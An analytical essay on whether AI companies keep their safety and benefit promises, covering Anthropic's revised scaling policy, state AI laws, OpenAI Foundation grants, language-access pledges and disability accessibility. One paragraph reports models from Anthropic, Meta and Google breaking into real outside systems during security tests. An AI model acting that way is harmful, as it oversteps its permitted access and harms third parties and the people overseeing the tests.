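It is debatable whether Anthropic admitted in February that it was promising less. It wrote frankly that parts of its plan had failed and that some requirements were very hard to meet alone, but its announcement did not use the word "pause", even though the commitment to pause was the best-known part of the policy. The company was more direct with the press. According to Firstpost, it confirmed to Business Insider that it would no longer abide by the commitment, citing "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

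A weakness of the timing test is that companies decide for themselves whether they have reached a threshold. If a company says it changed a threshold's definition before reaching it, its model may have been far from dangerous, or the company may have given itself the benefit of the doubt. Outside testers could reduce that uncertainty by testing the model against both the old and new definitions.

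The evidence supports both readings of Anthropic's record, but for different parts of it. Over three years, the company has promised to publish more and to stop in fewer circumstances. Much of what it gave up concerned safeguards that it had never defined or that may not be possible yet, so learning from experience is a plausible explanation. But experience alone wouldn't explain why so many changes came just before the old rules would have applied. OpenAI changed its rule about rivals when it was much further from the threshold, but was less open about what it was giving up.

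### Reports and disclosures

Anthropic has kept several promises that outsiders could check. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, including software that screens questions and answers for help with weapons. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That month it also published the first of its new risk reports, which are due every three to six months.

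Anthropic also reported that by April 2026 it had met two of its roadmap goals, launching a set of ambitious security projects and completing an internal report on how long it keeps data. These were easy goals, since launching a project is much easier than making it work. Anthropic replaced the first with more detailed goals for the projects.

Anthropic also admitted in October 2024 that it had fallen short of its own policy in four ways during the first year. Some tests were late, and some evaluations left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they could have underestimated its abilities. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case, and no outside body had to confirm that.

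*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic partly blamed the error, but also judged that the models had acted recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems, according to CNN (August 2026) and The Indian Express (September 2026).

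These incidents count against the companies' safety, though the companies were open in disclosing them. Such disclosures also make companies harder to compare, because a developer that runs more tests and publishes what goes wrong will look worse than one that does neither. The same problem affected the chemical firms, whose emissions may have looked high because the firms reported them carefully.

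Outside checks on Anthropic's reports are still limited. An external review is required only if a model has crossed the threshold for speeding up AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, has also been able to request a review and must approve the reviewers. A third party is supposed to check once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether those procedures made its models safer.

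In July, Anthropic changed its policy to require that at least 200 employees receive a complete risk report, rather than all staff with regular clearance. Others still get a version with minimal redactions. Limiting access to secrets is sensible as the company grows, but it leaves fewer people who could notice that a public report is misleading.

### From promises to state law

Some of these promises now have legal force in California. Its law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a developer that:

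- fails to publish a required document;
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

Only the state's attorney general can sue, so residents and campaign groups can't bring cases themselves the way disabled riders did against Uber and Lyft. The maximum fine for one violation equals the total accessiBe paid, and accessiBe is tiny compared with the leading AI companies. Cruise's experience suggests that companies worry far more about losing permission to operate than about a fine of that size.

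A company may still rewrite its framework. According to the National Law Review, the company must review the document at least once a year and update it within 30 days of any material change. The penalty is for breaking the framework, so a company that expects to break a rule can avoid the penalty by changing the rule first. The new version must be public, which makes it harder to change a rule quietly. But the law would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, or OpenAI from adding its rule about rivals.

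Companies can also choose which promises to put in the document the law covers. Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI published its own legal document in May 2026 and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI, 2026). The attorney general may be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy, though the ban on misleading statements might still cover some false claims about it.

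Legal requirements can also lead a company to bring back risks it had dropped from its safety framework. In April 2025, OpenAI moved risks of political manipulation from its Preparedness Framework to its terms of service. A year later, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European requirements, included a section on harmful manipulation.

SB 53 also gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people could soon be killed or badly hurt. From 2027 the state will publish yearly summaries, but these will be anonymised and aggregated (McGuireWoods, 2025), so the public could see whether incidents are becoming more common but not which companies had them. The law also protects employees who report safety risks, which may do more than the summaries to expose broken promises. Kahn's sources had no such protection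 when they described how OpenAI treated its 20% pledge.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). They must also publish safety frameworks, and they face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time, so neither state can have penalised anyone under these laws yet.

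Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Audits would address the main weakness of the existing frameworks, that companies mostly judge their own compliance. But if auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, a company with vague promises could pass more easily than one with strict promises.

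## AI companies' promises of wide access and benefit

The new state laws make AI companies follow their published plans for preventing severe harm, but they don't cover the companies' much broader promises about who will benefit from AI. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do) "benefits all of humanity", and OpenAI (2026) listed "democratization" first among its five guiding principles. *AI for everyone in every language* (Manyika, 2026), from Google, described a plan to go beyond translating text and build models that understand languages as people really use them. Google and Anthropic joined a pledge in September 2026 to make AI usable for billions more people in their own languages.

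The broadest of these statements are aspirations that nobody could prove a company had broken. A more useful test is whether a benefit came from a company's ordinary business or required money it would not otherwise have spent. Selling a good product can help people enormously, but a company would do that without any promise, so spending that brings in no sales is better evidence that a promise changed what the company did.

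### What ordinary sales deliver

AI companies can reasonably argue that scale and falling prices are themselves the benefit. A product that earns money can spread without donations or government orders. Free versions of chatbots can spread this way too, since some users later pay, but they usually have tighter limits than paid versions. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board of OpenAI's foundation, similarly wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) that AI is already changing "how people work, learn, and access care".

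Uber expected each wheelchair-accessible van ride in New Orleans to cost about $400, and it never launched the service there. Serving one more chatbot user costs very little by comparison, so an AI company has less reason to leave anyone out.

But a low price helps only people for whom the product works, and even a free chatbot is no use to a farmer whose language it misunderstands. The companies and charities behind the September pledge, set out in the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, acknowledge that many people also need electricity, an internet connection and a cheap device before better AI can reach them.

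People who rely on a foreign company's AI can also lose access to it. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of Mistral, told the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that every organisation using AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button" (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Mistral competes with the American companies, so it gains customers from this worry. But the US government did direct Anthropic to restrict two of its models later that year.

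Most of the money that US technology companies discussed at the summit was commercial investment. Microsoft said it was on pace to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030, and Google repeated its plan for a $15 billion AI hub in the Indian city of Visakhapatnam. Google also offered $30 million for government uses of AI and $30 million for science. The hub would cost 250 times as much as those two programmes together. New data centres may well help Indian users, but the companies expect to earn the money back. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's account of the summit, also shows that Microsoft and Google had already announced the two largest sums, so treating them as results of the summit would count them twice.

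Training programs are harder to classify. Microsoft promised to teach AI skills to 20 million Indian workers by 2028, and OpenAI is working with Indian universities to train 100,000 developers and students. These programs cost money and may help people find work, but they also produce future customers.

### The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion

The largest promise of money for the public came from OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI started as a nonprofit and moved its operations into a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The nonprofit then almost stopped making grants, according to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, and it gave away $7.6 million in 2024.

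In October 2025 OpenAI restructured and renamed its nonprofit the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation still controls the company and now also holds a stake in it, worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It committed $25 billion to health research and to "AI resilience", its term for reducing the technology's risks. The shares in the table are calculated from the $167 billion figure.

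| Period | Amount | Share of $167 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About $41 million granted | 0.02% |
| About April to early December 2026 | $1 billion in grants approved | 0.6% |
| No announced deadline | $25 billion committed | 15% |

The foundation has promised $25 billion but has set no date for giving it. When it made its first grants under the new structure, it had not said how quickly it would give the money away, according to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*. At the 2026 pace of about $1.5 billion a year, it would need almost 17 years, and probably longer, because some of its grants go to community programmes and other purposes outside the $25 billion. Its first year may be a poor guide to its later pace, though, because a new foundation usually takes time to hire staff and find good projects.

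On 24 March 2026 Taylor made a smaller promise with a deadline, writing that the foundation "expects to invest at least $1 billion" over the next year in work on diseases, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. Beaty (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*, described this as a pledge to give grants, which is firmer than Taylor's wording. An investment need not be a gift, and an expectation can turn out wrong without anyone breaking a promise.

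The foundation has nevertheless approved $1 billion in grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million of it, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元*, a Chinese news report from 4 December. If approvals count, it reached $1 billion more than three months early, but if only payments count, it has until March 2027 to pay out the rest.

The foundation also kept two smaller promises to community groups. In September 2025 it launched a $50 million fund for nonprofits. According to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*, it gave $40.5 million to 208 US organisations that December and the remaining $9.5 million later, then committed another $50 million for 2026. In October 2026 it announced that the second $50 million would go to 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, DC.

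The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) says grant recipients can spend the money as they choose and use any company's AI tools, or none, so these grants don't look like disguised sales. But OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, and both rounds went to groups in the United States, which has a small share of the world's population.

Other grants could help people in more countries. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets that researchers anywhere can use. One recipient, OpenADMET, will collect data on how the body absorbs and distributes small drug molecules, and run competitions to test whether AI can predict these processes. Mahajan and Trefethen argue that some data has great public value but no single institution has enough reason to pay for it. AI companies may gain from the data, but so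 may their competitors and researchers who buy nothing from OpenAI.

The foundation's independence from the company is less clear. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, heads its AI resilience programme, which plans to support independent testing of AI models. He knows the technology well, but his programme would pay for tests of models that his old colleagues build. The foundation's wealth consists almost entirely of OpenAI shares and rights to shares, so if a test it paid for damaged OpenAI's reputation, it could lose far more money than it spent on the test.

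Those shares also make the 0.02% for 2025 look worse than it was. The foundation received its new stake only in the last months of the year. It can't spend shares without selling them or borrowing against them, and $25 billion of them would be hard to sell quickly. These constraints help explain the slow start, but they are a weaker explanation for the lack of any schedule.

### Usage data and language tests promised in New Delhi

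At the summit in February 2026, AI companies also made two promises to the Indian government, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's list of participants includes Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani, Sarvam and Soket. Telecom Live's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names all of these except Amazon and Cohere.

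First, companies agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their AI. The aim is to produce evidence on "jobs, skills, productivity, and economic transformation", according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*. The findings are due by the next AI summit, in Geneva in 2027, so no company has missed the deadline yet.

Usage data could show whether AI reaches poorer countries, provided companies break the figures down by country and compare them with population. Suppose a country has 2% of the world's people but only 1% of a chatbot's users. If the number of users doubles everywhere, the company can truthfully say that it has doubled in that country, but people there are still only half as likely to use the chatbot as the world average. The figures also leave out anyone who gave up because a chatbot couldn't understand them,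 and only a survey of the public would find those people.

The companies' second promise was to improve how they test their models in underrepresented languages and cultures. Nolan reports that the purpose is to make AI more reliable outside English-speaking markets. But a company could run excellent tests in 50 languages, find that its model does badly in 40 of them, release it anyway and still keep its promise. The tests would be more useful if companies published the results for each language, because customers and governments could then see which models to avoid.

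Some companies announced related work at the summit. Anthropic said it would develop tests suited to India with the local organisations Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. These tests will help users only if Anthropic acts on the results. Cohere's research arm launched models covering more than 70 languages, which people can already download and run on their own devices.

Both promises are voluntary, and companies can report on them through the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, an international scheme in which developers describe their own practices. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan it was "a good sign" that there were any commitments at all, and he hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute objected that the official outcome left out risks such as child safety and loss of control, an objection that would stand even if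 the companies kept both promises.

### AI in the languages of 3.4 billion people

The September 2026 language pledge went further than the one in New Delhi because it set a goal for users. Sixty organisations promised that within five years an estimated 3.4 billion people, about two-fifths of the world's population, would be able to use AI "in their own language and voice". These people speak languages that appear too rarely in the data used to build AI. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Nvidia signed, along with governments, universities and charities, according to the Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation signed rather than OpenAI itself. Meta, which took part in the New Delhi commitments, was not among the first signatories.

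Mistakes in these languages can be dangerous. A pregnant woman in Malawi might tell a chatbot that her water has broken, and the model might translate this as "thrown away water". *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (Pollard, 2026) takes this example from a Gates Foundation report. Voice matters as well as text, because many people find typing difficult or can't read well.

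The pledge sets a numerical target and a deadline of September 2031, but the signatories have not yet said how well a model must work before they count a person as able to use it. They wrote that AI should let speakers "accomplish what matters to them", which is a good aim but doesn't specify how to measure success. They also promised benchmarks to track progress, and the choice of benchmark will matter a great deal. For example, a benchmark could compare a model's answers to 100 medical questions in English with its answers to the same 100 in another language.

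| Invented example | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in English | 95 | 98 |
| Right answers in the other language | 70 | 80 |
| Gap in right answers | 25 | 18 |
| Wrong answers in English | 5 | 2 |
| Wrong answers in the other language | 30 | 20 |
| Wrong answers compared with English | 6 times as many | 10 times as many |

The model has improved in both languages, and the gap in right answers has narrowed. But speakers of the other language now get ten times as many wrong answers as English speakers, up from six times as many. A company could accurately report either comparison. For a patient, the number of wrong answers matters more than either, and 20 wrong answers in 100 may still be too many for medical advice.

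A goal that counts people also gives the coalition little reason to help speakers of small languages. The coalition could leave out a thousand languages with 10,000 speakers each, 10 million people in all, and its result would still round to 3.4 billion. Starting with the largest languages makes sense if money is short, but the coalition will then reach some of the world's roughly 7,000 languages last or never. Ride-hailing companies made a similar choice when they offered accessible vans only in large cities.

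It is also unclear who will pay. Pollard reports that a secretariat will track each signatory's commitments, and that the Gates Foundation may encourage members to fill gaps. That is more supervision than the White House arranged for its voluntary commitments. But at its launch the coalition was still working out the details of its governance, which it planned to settle over the following year. Until each signatory publishes its own commitments, a company could contribute little and still share the credit.

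Google, one of the signatories, was already funding Project Vaani, which aims to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district of India so that AI can learn dialects as well as standard languages. The recordings may also help Google sell products in India, but collecting speech in remote districts is expensive, and the return is uncertain.

As with Responsible Care, success wouldn't prove that the pledge caused it, since the signatories expect the technology to keep improving. Researchers could better estimate the pledge's effect by comparing languages for which the coalition collected data with similar ones for which it did not.

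Some of this work doesn't depend on more powerful AI. Mark Suzman, who runs the Gates Foundation, told Pollard that he would want to build the language data "even if AI was frozen right now". People who can't use current models in their own language may benefit more from better data in that language than from stronger models, though companies sometimes cite wide benefit as a reason to develop stronger models quickly.

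### What disabled users have received

Blind people have gained a great deal from AI that describes images. Be My Eyes, an app that connects blind people with sighted volunteers, began offering descriptions from an OpenAI model in 2023. Users can ask follow-up questions about a picture to get the details they need, rather than relying on the description a web page provides. Developers have also used AI to improve captions for deaf people and to help people with dyslexia write.

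Much of this benefit comes from the ordinary product. A model that can describe a photograph for an online shop can also describe one for a blind person, so adding the service costs far less than converting a minivan for wheelchair users. When disabled people need something that other customers don't, products become harder to get right, and companies have to spend money on testing and changes.

In *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025) studied accessibility work at a large technology company by interviewing 25 people who worked on AI there, including engineers, product managers and safety analysts. Seven identified as disabled. The study doesn't name the company, but all six researchers worked there and five list Google as their employer.

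Staff described friction between two groups of specialists. Accessibility teams traditionally check whether people can operate a product, for instance with a screen reader. Responsible-AI teams check a model's output for problems such as racist or sexist answers. Staff had trouble deciding which group should handle problems with how a model portrays disabled people. The two groups' guidelines sometimes contradicted each other, and existing bias checks tended to focus on aspects of identity other than disability.

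A safety analyst saw an image model give a disabled person an extra hand, a fault that didn't appear in its pictures of other people. The model also showed disabled people only when the user asked for them. A research manager got an image of an angry old man in a wheelchair. A research engineer thought the models' relentless positivity led them to portray disabled people as inspiring simply for being disabled. He also traced an early model's excess of people with cerebral palsy or in wheelchairs to particular training data, but never tried to change the data because that was complicated.

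The interviews show that these problems occurred, but not how common they were. Moharana and colleagues recruited partly through accessibility discussion groups, whose members may notice more faults than their coworkers do. But they had reason to be tactful because the interviewers worked for the same company. Several participants doubted that features they had worked on would be accessible, because nobody had tested those features with disabled people.

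Staff who wanted to fix such problems often relied on informal groups of volunteers, as once happened at Twitter. Volunteers can do good work but can rarely delay a launch.

WCAG, the usual technical standard, doesn't fill the gap because it covers a chatbot's buttons and menus but not what the model writes or draws. A chatbot could therefore fully meet the standard, and any legal duty to follow it, and still give a disabled user insulting or useless answers.

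Outsiders can test chatbots for unfair answers. Moharana and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which ChatGPT ranked better-qualified applicants whose CVs mentioned disability below applicants whose CVs did not. The result applies to the model of that time, but anyone with a chatbot account can submit pairs of CVs to a newer model, much like the paired ride requests in New York.
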